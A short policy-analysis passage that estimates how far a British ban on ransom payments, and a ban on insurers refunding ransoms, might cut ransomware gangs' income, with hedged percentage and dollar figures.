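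If Britain supplies 2 to 9 percent of world ransom income, and the organisations covered by the ban pay 20 to 40 percent of that, the ban could cut world ransom income by 0.4 to 3.6 percent. On a world total of $900 million, that is roughly $4 million to $32 million a year. These are guesses, and they assume that every covered organisation obeys and that gangs don't replace the lost income elsewhere.

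A gang that lost 3.6 percent of its income could still easily afford an AI bill like n0n's. The ban would matter more to a gang that specialised in British hospitals, but such a gang could move to another country.

Stopping insurers from refunding ransoms anywhere in the British economy might cut criminals' income by a similar amount. If the Dutch pattern held in Britain, removing the effect of insurance would reduce ransoms by roughly 23 to 45 percent. The cut would be smaller if British firms are less likely than Dutch firms to have ransom cover, which they may be. A hospital with no other way to recover could still pay with its own money.
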